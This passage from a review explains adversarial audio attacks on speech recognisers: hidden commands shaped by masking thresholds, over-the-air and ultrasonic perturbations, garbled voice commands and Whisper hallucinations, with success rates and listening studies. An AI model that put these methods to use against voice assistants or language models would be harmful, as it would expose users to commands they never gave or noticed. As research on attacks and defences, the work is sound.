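Researchers call such an example targeted. An untargeted example only has to cause some error, often a misspelling, which is of little use to someone who wants a device to carry out a command.

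Attackers find the perturbation with the same mathematics that trains the network. During training, software calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's parameters would affect the probability of the right text, then adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording. The software calculates how a tiny change in each audio sample would affect the probability of *y*, changes every sample slightly to make *y* more likely, and repeats. The calculation requires the network's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

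Recognisers differ in how they compute the probability of a text. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a network that divides each second of sound into 50 frames. For each frame, it estimates the probability of every letter, a space and a blank. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the system merges consecutive repeats and then removes the blanks. Many sequences therefore produce the same text, and the probability of that text is the sum of their probabilities.

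Suppose a recording has two frames and the target text is the letter "a". Three sequences give this text: "a" twice, "a" then a blank, and a blank then "a". If the network gives "a" a probability of 0.1 in each frame and the blank 0.9, the target's probability is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19. A perturbation that raises "a" to 0.6 and lowers the blank to 0.4 in each frame increases the target's probability to 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84.

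Making the target likely is only half of the attacker's problem, because a loud enough perturbation can produce almost any text. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, combined the two aims in one quantity, which the software makes as small as it can:

$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),\,y) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

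The first term is large when the network considers the target text unlikely. The second measures how far the perturbation rises above the masking threshold of the original recording:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

Here *p*₍δ₎(*k*) is the level of the perturbation at frequency *k* in one short stretch of sound, *θ*₍x₎(*k*) is the masking threshold there, both in decibels, and *K* is the number of frequencies. With three frequencies, if the perturbation is 5 dB below the threshold at the first, 10 dB below at the second and 6 dB above at the third, only the third counts, and the penalty is 6/3 = 2. A perturbation entirely below the threshold adds no penalty, however much energy it has. The number *α* sets how much audibility matters relative to success.

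The playback volume is unknown, so Qin and colleagues treat the loudest component of each stretch of audio as if it were at 96 dB, far louder than normal speech. This is cautious, because at a lower volume more of the perturbation falls below the absolute threshold of hearing. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to hide perturbations that people can add to recordings of their own voices to hinder cloning.

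### Why a quiet sound can be easier to hear than a loud one

Carlini and Wagner limited the overall loudness of the perturbation. They measured it as the ratio, in decibels, of the perturbation's largest sample to the original recording's largest sample. Their average was −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's peak is about a thirty-fifth of the original's.

This measure does not account for how a sound's energy is distributed across frequencies. In the masking measurements described earlier, an 80 dB band of noise hid a tone of up to 76 dB at its centre, while an 80 dB tone hid a surrounding band of noise only up to 56 dB. An attacker could therefore add a 70 dB tone to the noise without anyone hearing it, but 60 dB noise added around the tone would be audible. A rule that every perturbation must be at least 15 dB quieter than the original would forbid the inaudible tone, which is only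 10 dB quieter, and allow the audible noise, which is 20 dB quieter.

Masking also depends on timing. If someone speaks at 65 dB, a perturbation 31 dB quieter is about 34 dB. A loud vowel may mask it, but in a pause between sentences it is well above the faintest sound the ear can detect.

In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) compared the two approaches on DeepSpeech. They altered 100 recordings of read speech so that the recogniser transcribed each as "open the door", once with only a limit on total energy and once with an added penalty based on the masking threshold. Every attempt succeeded. The penalty lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means the perturbation had about 2.4 times as much power, but a standard automatic estimate of speech quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. They used this estimate in place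 of human listeners, so their result shows only that one model of hearing is consistent with another.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) provides stronger evidence from a later listening experiment. The masked perturbations had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 7.1 dB, compared with 22.7 dB for perturbations limited by energy, so the masked ones were about 37 times as powerful relative to the original audio. The 25 participants still ranked the masked versions higher for quality and clarity, with an average rank of 1.18 out of four, where 1 was best, compared with 2.58 for the energy-limited versions.

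### What the early attacks showed about hearing

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and chose ten incorrect target texts for each. They produced an adversarial example for every pair, counting only those transcribed exactly as the target text. The added sound was about 15 to 45 dB quieter than the original recording, and it had to be about 0.1 dB louder for each additional letter in the target text.

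Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music, which contains no speech to modify, as a sentence took a louder perturbation, −20 dB on average. Making it transcribe speech as silence took less than −45 dB. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the ease of silencing speech explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the perturbation can suppress unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target.

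Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker who has the network's parameters can make it produce any transcript they choose. They argued that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible and invited readers to listen, but they did not test this on listeners. Qin and colleagues later tested the same method, and most listeners heard the perturbation.

At about the same time, Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 thresholds to hide commands in both speech and music. They attacked a Kaldi recogniser trained on more than 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud. They succeeded in up to 98% of cases when they let the perturbation exceed the calculated threshold by as much as 40 dB. When they allowed no excess and used music as the cover, 91 of 100 attempts succeeded.

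Stricter limits made the search harder. For the same amount of computing on speech recordings, the word error rate for the hidden text was about 2% without the threshold, 36% with an allowance of 20 dB above it, and 138% with no allowance. (Inserted words can push the rate above 100%.) Even with no allowance, some of the added sound exceeded the threshold, partly because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. Such allowances are still common enough that "psychoacoustically hidden" does not necessarily mean "below the threshold". *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), for example, uses allowances from 0 to 40 dB on networks that clean up noisy speech.

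Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed room. In one, 22 people typed out what they heard. They made errors in 12.59% of words in the originals and 12.61% in the altered versions, and the only hidden words they wrote down were common ones such as "is" and "the", which also occurred in the original sentences. In the other test, 27 people rated altered recordings against the originals. They rated recordings altered using the thresholds higher than those altered without them, but usually lower than the originals, though the difference from the original nearly disappeared for one recording of birdsong. The tests showed that people could not understand the hidden commands, but not that the changes were inaudible.

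Qin and colleagues aimed for that harder goal. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser built as a single network, using 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Each target was a full sentence of about the same length as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 adversarial examples as exactly the target sentence, but it got only 58.6% of sentences entirely right on the unaltered recordings.

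Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online for the listening study and excluded three who failed control questions. Participants wore headphones and could replay the recordings. The table compares the participants' answers with those from the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, who attacked a more recent recogniser trained on the same collection.

| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered recording (%) | Perturbation limited by loudness or energy (%) | Perturbation limited by masking threshold (%) |
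|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in the recording (Qin and colleagues) | 81 | 34 | 77 |
| Identical to the original (Qin and colleagues) | 85 | 24 | 76 |
| Recording is clean (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 82 | 14 | 36 |
| Identical to the original (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 90 | 0 | 44 |

In the study by Qin and colleagues, listeners who heard a single recording reported noise in the masked version about as often as in the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hearing one recording is closest to an attack, since a victim has no original to compare. Listeners who heard both versions picked out the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

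Ettenhofer and colleagues used a more detailed model of masking, yet more of their listeners noticed the change. When given both versions, listeners identified the original 80% of the time, at least as often as with the energy-limited perturbations. The two studies used different recognisers, recordings and questions. Ettenhofer and colleagues also tested only a couple of recordings of each kind, and they told people to listen for artefacts and manipulations, which may have made them more suspicious. Using the masking threshold makes a perturbation harder to hear, but it does not guarantee that nobody will hear it.

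All three early attacks assumed full access to the recogniser and fed it the altered file directly. Carlini and Wagner left open whether their examples would work on a different recogniser.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and noise

An attacker who wants to reach a smart speaker has to play the recording aloud. What the microphone then picks up is roughly

$$(x+\delta) * r + g$$

where *g* is background noise and *r* is the room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single click would leave. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds a delayed and usually weaker copy of the sound for every echo.

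Echoes change the balance between frequencies. An echo that travels 17 cm farther than the direct sound arrives about half a millisecond later. That delay is half a cycle of a 1 kHz tone, which the echo partly cancels, and a full cycle of a 2 kHz tone, which it strengthens. The loudspeaker and microphone also respond more strongly to some frequencies than others. The recording starts at an unpredictable moment, so the recogniser divides it into frames at different points from those the attacker planned.

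Recognisers can transcribe ordinary speech despite much noise and distortion because they learn from many voices and recordings. A perturbation that hides a command in other audio relies on precise changes at many frequencies and moments, so small errors can undo it. Carlini and Wagner found that their examples failed when they added random noise too weak to change the transcript of normal speech. They could make examples that withstood such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression.

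Qin and colleagues used simulated rooms to measure the effect of echoes. Lingvo transcribed 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly in these rooms. The masked examples had all worked when given to Lingvo as files, but none worked in the simulated rooms.

The remedy is to design the perturbation for many rooms at once. Instead of making the target likely for one clean file, the software makes it likely on average over a range of simulated rooms:

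$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\ell_{net}(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

Here *t* is the effect of one room drawn at random from a set 𝒯 of possible rooms, and 𝔼 is the average. Perturbations made this way succeeded in about 63% of trials in simulated rooms that Qin and colleagues had not used to design them.

Those perturbations were easy to hear, so Qin and colleagues applied the masking penalty. They argue that a room should not unmask a perturbation, because it filters the original sound and the perturbation in nearly the same way and so leaves the gap between them about the same. Keeping the examples robust was difficult, as the method failed to adapt 19% of them and the success rate fell to about 50%.

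Masking was also much less effective than before. Listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 100% of those made for robustness alone and 6% of the unaltered ones. A perturbation that must work in many different rooms needs more energy than the masking threshold allows. Qin and colleagues said that their examples did not yet work when played through a real loudspeaker.

Szurley and Kolter used a real loudspeaker, but in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb echoes. With a single loudspeaker, the transcripts contained errors on average. When they played the original audio through one loudspeaker and the perturbation through another beside it, the recogniser produced the target phrase in three of four trials. The attack may fail in a living room, where walls and furniture reflect sound. Szurley and Kolter also expected the noise reduction in home devices, which often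 combine several microphones, to weaken it severely.

Ettenhofer and colleagues found that their robust perturbations worked much less well in a furnished office than in simulated rooms. In simulation, the word error rate averaged 37% over four target phrases. In the office, it was 95% when the recordings were played from 50 cm away, and no recording produced the whole target. At 3 m, the rate was 99%. Adding the masking penalty raised the rate at 50 cm to 97%.

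Tailoring the simulated echoes to the office lowered the word error rate for the phrase "please open the door" to 75%, and 8.4% of plays were transcribed exactly as the target. Two of the 50 recordings worked on every play and account for nearly half of those successes. These perturbations were made without a masking penalty, and listeners judged only 2% of recordings made with the general version of this method to be clean. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that the simulation left out too much, particularly the effect of the loudspeaker and microphone.

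Other researchers have had more success with a different recogniser, Kaldi. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports that a later version of Schönherr and colleagues' attack produced examples that worked over the air in different rooms.

An audible perturbation may still escape attention. *PhantomSound* (2023) describes a test in which 20 volunteers, most of them at home, pretended to talk to a voice assistant while a perturbation played. Most heard it from a short distance, but fewer than half considered it abnormal, and it seemed less odd as the distance grew. This supports the claim that users may ignore the sound, which is weaker than the claim that it is masked.

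### Tests on newer systems

Recent work on newer recognisers than those in the early studies has not removed the conflict between robustness and inaudibility. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked wav2vec 2.0, an openly available recogniser from 2020. He designed his perturbations for more than 700 simulated rooms and simulated the loudspeaker, the microphone and random shifts in timing. He then played each resulting recording ten times through a portable speaker to a laptop.

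The best recording produced exactly the target text in four of ten plays, with an average word error rate of 9%. The attack succeeded twice when the simulation left out the loudspeaker and microphone, and once when it left out the timing shifts. When the simulation left out the rooms, the attack never succeeded and the word error rate rose to 87%.

Protopopov expected the masking penalty to reduce the success rate, but the same attack without it failed on all ten plays. He gives no firm explanation. The penalty may have helped by forcing a much longer search, about 11.5 hours instead of one, during which the perturbation had to keep working in every simulated room. The penalty never reached its planned strength, because the computing required grew too fast, and the perturbation remained audible as noise. Ten plays of one recording are too few to give a reliable success rate, and there was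 no formal listening test.

Some recent work on OpenAI's Whisper aims to remove text rather than insert it. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it generates an end marker. Earlier researchers found a short sound that makes Whisper generate this marker too soon, whatever speech follows. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studied attacks that suppress part of the output and found that a low-pass filter could be an effective defence. Suppression can hide speech from automatic transcription, but it does not give a voice assistant a command.

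Masked perturbations also affect networks that process sound without transcribing it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested four leading networks that remove noise from speech. The perturbations made all four output unintelligible sound, even when the input was almost clean. In one study, audio and multimedia experts transcribed the output and tried to tell altered inputs from the originals. The attack was untargeted, so it ruined the speech without replacing it with chosen words. The over-the-air tests were simulated.

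These results suggest that masked commands work best in audio files that software transcribes directly, such as podcasts or videos. None of the experiments described here combined a full hidden sentence, a real room and a listening test in which people failed to notice the change.

### A perturbation delivered by ultrasound

An attacker can avoid the masking limit by sending the perturbation as ultrasound. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, called VRIFLE, which works while a person is talking to a voice assistant. The ultrasound carries a perturbation instead of a spoken command. The microphone's nonlinearity shifts the perturbation into the speech band, where it mixes with the user's voice, and the recogniser transcribes the mixture as the text the attacker chose.

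Li and colleagues first tested whether ordinary ultrasonic commands could achieve the same result. They played ten such commands to four phones and had a commercial service transcribe the recordings. When nobody was speaking, the service got 10.8% of characters wrong. When a recording of a user's voice played at the same time, the two voices interfered and the error rate rose to as much as 96%, even with stronger ultrasound.

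A perturbation can be designed to override the user's speech. Since nobody in the room hears it, it can also be louder and longer than one masked by speech or music. Li and colleagues made universal perturbations, which work even if the attacker doesn't know what the user will say or exactly when. One kind forces a chosen command into the transcript. Another makes the recogniser ignore speech, so that the end of a long request, or an attempt to correct the device, is missing from the transcript. Li and colleagues report that a single perturbation made the recogniser ignore up to 27,531 utterances not used in its design, and that another altered 18,956. The longest range they report is 10 m.

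Ultrasound brings back the hardware problem, however. The earlier experiments with Siri showed that phones differ greatly in how they demodulate it, and distortion ruins a perturbation more easily than it ruins speech. Li and colleagues therefore modelled how the ultrasound and the microphone distort the signal, and designed the perturbation to work after that distortion. Their attack, VRIFLE, needs no masking, but the attacker must have access to a similar phone, the recogniser's parameters, and a clear line from the ultrasonic source to the device. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues use near-ultrasound from ordinary devices and do not need the model's parameters, but they deliver complete spoken prompts to language models rather than perturbations of a user's speech.

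## Sounds that people hear but do not recognise as speech

Ultrasonic and masked commands work only if people nearby hear nothing unusual. Other hidden commands are plainly audible but sound like static or electronic chatter. A sound is audible if a listener can detect it, and intelligible if the listener can make out its words. A burst of noise as loud as a conversation can be unintelligible to everyone in the room, yet a recogniser can still transcribe it as "open the door".

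Someone who hears a strange noise can look for its source, so these commands depend on people ignoring them. *Cocaine Noodles*, a 2015 paper on such commands by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, argues that odd electronic noises occur even in quiet offices and that people almost always ignore them, but it does not test this claim.

### What the features leave out

Recognisers discard part of every recording before the network receives it. At each frequency, the Fourier transform gives two numbers, *a* and *b*, which together describe how strong the wave is and when its peaks arrive. Most recognisers keep only the strength:

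$$|X| = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, the strength is 5. It is also 5 if *a* is 5 and *b* is 0, although the peaks come at a different moment. A frame contains many frequencies, so a huge number of different waveforms have the same strength at every frequency. Reversing a short stretch of sound also leaves these strengths unchanged, so the samples 1, 2, 3 have the same strengths as 3, 2, 1.

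Sorting the energies into mel bands loses more detail, because only each band's total is kept. Many older recognisers then compressed these totals further. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes how CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, reduces a frame of 410 samples to 13 numbers. Very different stretches of sound can therefore give almost the same 13 numbers.

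Engineers discard this detail because recognisers can identify words without it, but people hear the difference. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that people hear a waveform full of sudden jumps as noise. An attacker can therefore look for a sound that has the same features as a spoken command but enough sudden jumps for people to hear it as noise. Model metamers extend this idea from the features to the network itself. They are artificial sounds that produce the same response inside a network as a natural recording.

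### Garbled commands from 2015 to 2019

Vaidya and colleagues named their paper after a known mistake. Google Now, then the assistant on Android phones, often mistook the spoken words "cocaine noodles" for its wake phrase, "OK Google". To make their own commands, the researchers computed coarse features from a recording and rebuilt a sound from those features alone. The rebuilt sound kept roughly what a recogniser needs, with noise in place of the rest.

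Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates. Together they picked 105, then used listeners' answers to select the ones that were hardest to understand. All the selected versions of five commands worked on a Samsung phone running Google Now in a quiet room. Because the team chose these versions by hand, their success rate does not show how often the method produces a working command.

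The listeners were online workers, who earned a bonus for correct transcriptions and could replay the recordings. Vaidya and colleagues counted the speech sounds each worker got wrong and divided by the number in the command, but did not report how many workers understood each command. For "OK Google", more than 95% of transcriptions of the ordinary recording were perfect, while the median transcription of the garbled version had as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds. People wrote "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Seek approval", though one wrote "Open Google". Garbling made less difference to the longer commands, possibly because the context helped.

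The following year, Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack against a newer version of Google's recogniser on two phones, with background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. They also attacked Sphinx with full knowledge of its parameters. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the recogniser got the command right and the percentage of listeners' transcriptions that conveyed its meaning.

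| Command | Recogniser, ordinary | Recogniser, garbled | Listeners, ordinary | Listeners, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" (Google Now) | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" (Google Now) | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" (Google Now) | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |
| Commands for Sphinx | not tested | 82 | 74 | less than 1 |

Only "OK Google" worked as the attackers intended. Garbling made "turn on airplane mode" harder for both people and phones to recognise, and "call 911" harder only for phones. Each phone figure comes from just 40 trials. The phones also failed to detect speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 m away.

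For Sphinx, Carlini and colleagues searched directly for a sound that the system would score as the right sequence of speech sounds, rather than starting from a recording. Each speech sound was far shorter than in normal speech, which made it harder for people to recognise but had fairly little effect on Sphinx. Of 377 transcriptions by listeners, only one conveyed the meaning of the command, and three-quarters contained no correct words. Sphinx recognised one command in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away, in a room with almost no background noise. That command took 32 hours to make, and the team had tuned it to one particular loudspeaker.

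Abdullah and colleagues did not need the recogniser's parameters. They distorted recorded commands by reversing short pieces, scrambling the timing of the waves at each frequency, speeding up the speech and adding high-pitched tones. The tones lie above the range that recognisers use, so a filter removes them, but a listener hears them over the speech and they hide the command.

They tested ten recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. For every test phrase, they found garbled versions that each recogniser could transcribe when given the audio file. They then played the most distorted versions aloud to seven of the recognisers from about 30 cm away, and 35 of 39 plays succeeded. Four of those successes were on a Kaldi system that had failed on every command until they used less distorted versions. Two other systems, which identify speakers by voice, still matched the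 garbled recordings to the right people.

The features of garbled audio match those of ordinary audio only approximately, because a recogniser's frame contains several of the reversed pieces, and reversing each one separately changes the spectrum of the whole frame. Every recogniser failed beyond a certain degree of distortion.

Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening study, so they did not measure how many people could understand their commands. They argued that online studies leave too much uncontrolled, including listeners' ages, first languages and headphones, and that a small study would add only anecdotes to established research on hearing. That research gives good reason to expect the commands to be hard to understand, but it cannot establish how many people would understand a particular one. Researchers' own judgement is a poor substitute for a listening study. Carlini and colleagues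 thought their garbled "call 911" was unintelligible, but listeners transcribed it correctly 94% of the time.

These recognisers all predate Whisper and current audio-language models. Many newer systems still start from a spectrogram that leaves out the timing of the waves, so different sounds can produce similar spectrograms. But their networks and training data are different, so the early success rates may not apply to them.

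### Why comprehension is hard to measure

An attacker who picks a garbled command by ear already knows what it says, and people who know the words often hear them in a sound that was meaningless to them before. This effect, called priming, can lead an attacker to reject a command that no victim would understand. The mistake over "call 911" was the opposite one of accepting a command that listeners could understand. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the phrase may have been familiar to their American listeners.

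Asking people to write down what they hear avoids telling them the answer, but it can miss partial understanding. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), 17 people listened to 12 nonsense sounds that the assistant had accepted as commands. Three of them recognised "turn on light" in one recording, and nobody identified any other command. One listener wrote "hands off the yacht", and another wrote "pern pon clight", which sounds close to "turn on light" but would count as a complete failure.

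Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, used easier questions to look for such partial understanding. They made new recordings with the method Carlini and colleagues had used against Sphinx. In a supporting test, people who could play each recording once and had to write it down got 0.6% right. In the main experiments, other listeners chose between two possible answers to each question, so that guessing would be right half the time:

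| Task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Pick which of two recordings is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6 |
| Decide whether a single recording is speech | 62.2 |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase after hearing it once | 69.8 |
| Solve a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6 |

These results are well above chance, but they do not mean that people understood two-thirds of the recordings. Suppose a listener knows the answer in a fraction *k* of trials and guesses in the others. The proportion correct is then

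$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

On this simple model, the score of 69.8% implies that listeners knew the next word about 40% of the time (*k* ≈ 0.40), and the score of 64.6% implies that they knew the answer to the sum about 29% of the time (*k* ≈ 0.29). Both rates are far higher than the transcriptions suggested.

The sums are the strongest evidence that people understood whole messages, because mishearing one word usually leads to a wrong answer. Someone who caught only "minus" might guess that the smaller number was right. Lepori and Firestone therefore separately analysed the trials where this strategy would give the wrong answer, and listeners still got 67.8% of them right.

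The conditions favoured the listeners, who knew that the recordings contained hidden English. The phrases were familiar, and the next-word task used the 20 that earlier listeners had most reliably identified as speech. In an attack, the victim may hear a command only once, while busy with something else and with no reason to listen for words.

Carlini and colleagues came closer to that situation when they put a garbled phrase between two ordinary spoken ones and asked people to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to write down the garbled part. This fits Lepori and Firestone's results if the garbled phrases sound much less like speech than a human voice does, but more like speech than the same recordings played backwards. The low transcription rates therefore support the claim that an unsuspecting person will probably miss the command, but they don't show that people are unable to hear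 the words.

### Words that nobody spoke

Recognisers also make the opposite mistake and transcribe words that nobody has spoken or hidden in the audio. Researchers call this hallucination and have studied it most closely in Whisper. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Invention was more common in recordings with long pauses.

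The rate is much higher when a recording contains no speech at all. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) played sounds of many kinds and lengths to Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one version, large-v3, wrote something for 40.3% of them. The output often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, fillers or phrases typical of subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.88% for the same version on a different set of sounds, so neither figure is a general rate for Whisper.

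Other recognisers make the same mistake. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested four other systems on noise recordings that should have produced no text. The systems produced text for 25 to 36% of the files.

Whisper generates each piece of text based on both the sound and the text it has already produced. When the sound gives little indication of what to write, Whisper can rely on patterns learned from its training text, and one invented word makes words that plausibly follow it more likely. Barański and colleagues found that the rate of invented text varied with the length of the recording, which suggests that this step-by-step process is part of the cause.

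A recogniser perceives more than people do only if it recovers something that is in the sound. Garbled commands meet this condition because different garbled phrases produce different, predictable transcripts, and Lepori and Firestone's listeners could recover some of the words too. Silence contains no words, so any sentence Whisper writes for it is wrong. A recogniser that transcribes silence as speech has missed a difference that people hear easily.

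Some of the output does reflect the sound. Whisper sometimes writes a marker for applause or imitates an animal noise. Studies that count any text as an error would count an applause marker as one even if the recording contained clapping. A person would also hear the clapping, so here too the system is not detecting anything that people cannot hear.

Attempts to fix the problem also suggest that invented text does not come from unusual sensitivity to faint words. If it did, suppressing it should make Whisper noticeably worse at transcribing speech. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple rule applied to the activity of Whisper's audio network could detect hallucinations. By adjusting this activity, they cut the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

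Barański and colleagues compare these errors to accidental adversarial examples. Unlike hidden commands, the errors contain no message that someone chose. The same phrases recur often, so the team compiled the most common ones into a list, the "Bag of Hallucinations", which software can use to find and delete them.

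## Speech too faint for people to follow

Speech murmured across a café, unlike silence, contains words, and a phone might transcribe them even if a person sitting beside it cannot make them out. Whether recognisers do this better than people depends on the noise, the room and the listener.

Researchers compare people and recognisers by mixing clear speech with noise. A common measure is the speech reception threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener or recogniser gets half the words right, so a lower threshold is better. At −8 dB, the noise has about six times the power of the speech. *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures* (Karbasi, Bleeck and Kolossa, 2020) uses listening tests in which people's threshold depended heavily on the kind of noise. It was −8.8 dB in white noise, a steady hiss, and −4.8 dB in babble,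 the sound of many people talking at once. At −6 dB, the same listeners would get more than half the words right in white noise but fewer than half in babble.

### Tests on the same recordings

Recognisers of the 1990s made far more mistakes than people, even in quiet. By 2018, recognisers matched people in simple conditions. In *Comparing human and automatic speech recognition in simple and complex acoustic scenes*, Spille, Kollmeier and Meyer (2018) tested people and a neural recogniser on speech from a small vocabulary. Both had a recognition threshold at a signal-to-noise ratio of about −7 to −8 dB, in both babble and steady noise with the spectrum of speech.

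In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared newer systems with British listeners on recordings in speech-shaped noise and in pub noise. In some recordings, the talker wore a face mask. The largest version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they did equally well. The listeners did better than Whisper's base version and both versions of wav2vec 2.0.

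De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, provide more recent figures. Twenty people transcribed English recordings averaging 11 seconds, some clean and some with background noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −2.5 to 10 dB. They could pause and replay the audio. These are the word error rates for people and some of the recognisers:

| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech (%) | Noisy speech (%) |
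|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 14.4 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Whisper Base | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9 | 29.8 |
| QuartzNet | 5.4 | 41.8 |

In noise, the two best recognisers made fewer than half as many errors as people. But the noise was moderate, and people got most of the words right. The result is good evidence that some recognisers transcribe noisy speech more accurately than people, but weak evidence that they can transcribe speech nobody can follow.

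Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, used harder conditions, mixing Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At the lowest ratio, −10 dB, the noise had ten times the power of the speech. Listeners could replay each sentence as often as they liked before repeating it aloud. The table gives the word error rates:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Sighted listeners (%) | Blind listeners (%) | Listeners with hearing loss (%) | Whisper (%) | TurboScribe (%) |
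|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 dB | 5 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| +5 dB | 12 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 18 |
| −5 dB | 25 | 10 | 55 | 30 | 35 |
| −10 dB | 40 | 15 | 75 | 45 | 50 |

Neither recogniser differed significantly from the sighted listeners, who had normal hearing. Aldholmi notes that Arabic makes up only a small share of the training data for models such as Whisper, so the recognisers might have done better in English.

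The differences between groups of people were much larger. At −10 dB, the blind listeners made a third as many errors as Whisper, while those with hearing loss, who had taken off their hearing aids, made many more. Each of these two groups had only ten people, and the exact figures are uncertain. When Aldholmi splits the results by type of sentence, sighted listeners have error rates of 32% for commands and 18% for questions at −10 dB, which cannot average to an overall rate of 40%. Whisper's figures are also inconsistent.

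### Rooms and competing voices

People understand speech better than recognisers do when there are echoes and sounds from several directions. Spille and colleagues tested both with moving talkers and noise from all around. To get half the words right, their recogniser needed speech with about 17 times as much power relative to the noise as people did, a gap of 12.3 dB.

A voice from the left reaches the left ear sooner, and usually louder, than the right ear. The brain uses these differences to separate the voice from noise from other directions. Spille and colleagues gave their recogniser information it would normally lack, such as the talker's true position, to measure how much each kind of error contributed to the gap. They attributed 2.1 dB to errors in locating the talker and 3.2 dB to missing information that helps distinguish men's voices from women's, but more than half of the gap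 remained.

Newer systems have not closed the gap with human listeners. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested Whisper with sentences of the kind used to diagnose hearing loss. For German speech in rooms with echoes, the gap was at least 5.9 dB. Part of this gap is due to language, because using German worsened Whisper's threshold by 4.9 dB.

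Without echoes, the largest version recognised unpredictable American English sentences about as well as a person with mild hearing loss. But Hoffner and colleagues estimate that it can do better than people with normal hearing on American English in an echo-free room. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise*, a short summary of other research, reports that modern recognisers perform like people with anything from normal hearing to mild hearing loss.

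A second voice is a different problem from noise because the listener has to choose which voice to follow. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) mixed pairs of three-minute stories at equal levels, with one story read by a man and the other by a woman. They asked 40 people and several audio-language models to concentrate on one voice, then answer multiple-choice questions about both stories.

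For stories in Hindi, native speakers correctly answered 91% of questions about the voice they were trying to follow. GPT-4o Audio scored 83.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score higher than the native speakers, at 97%. On questions about the other voice, the native speakers scored 59%, compared with 82% for GPT-4o Audio and 82.5% for Gemini, although the models had also been told to focus on one voice.

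This is an advantage for anyone who wants to know what was said in the background of a recording. But people could understand the background voice quite well when they concentrated on it, so it was not too faint for them. Answering questions about two long stories also tests memory.

### What gives a machine an advantage

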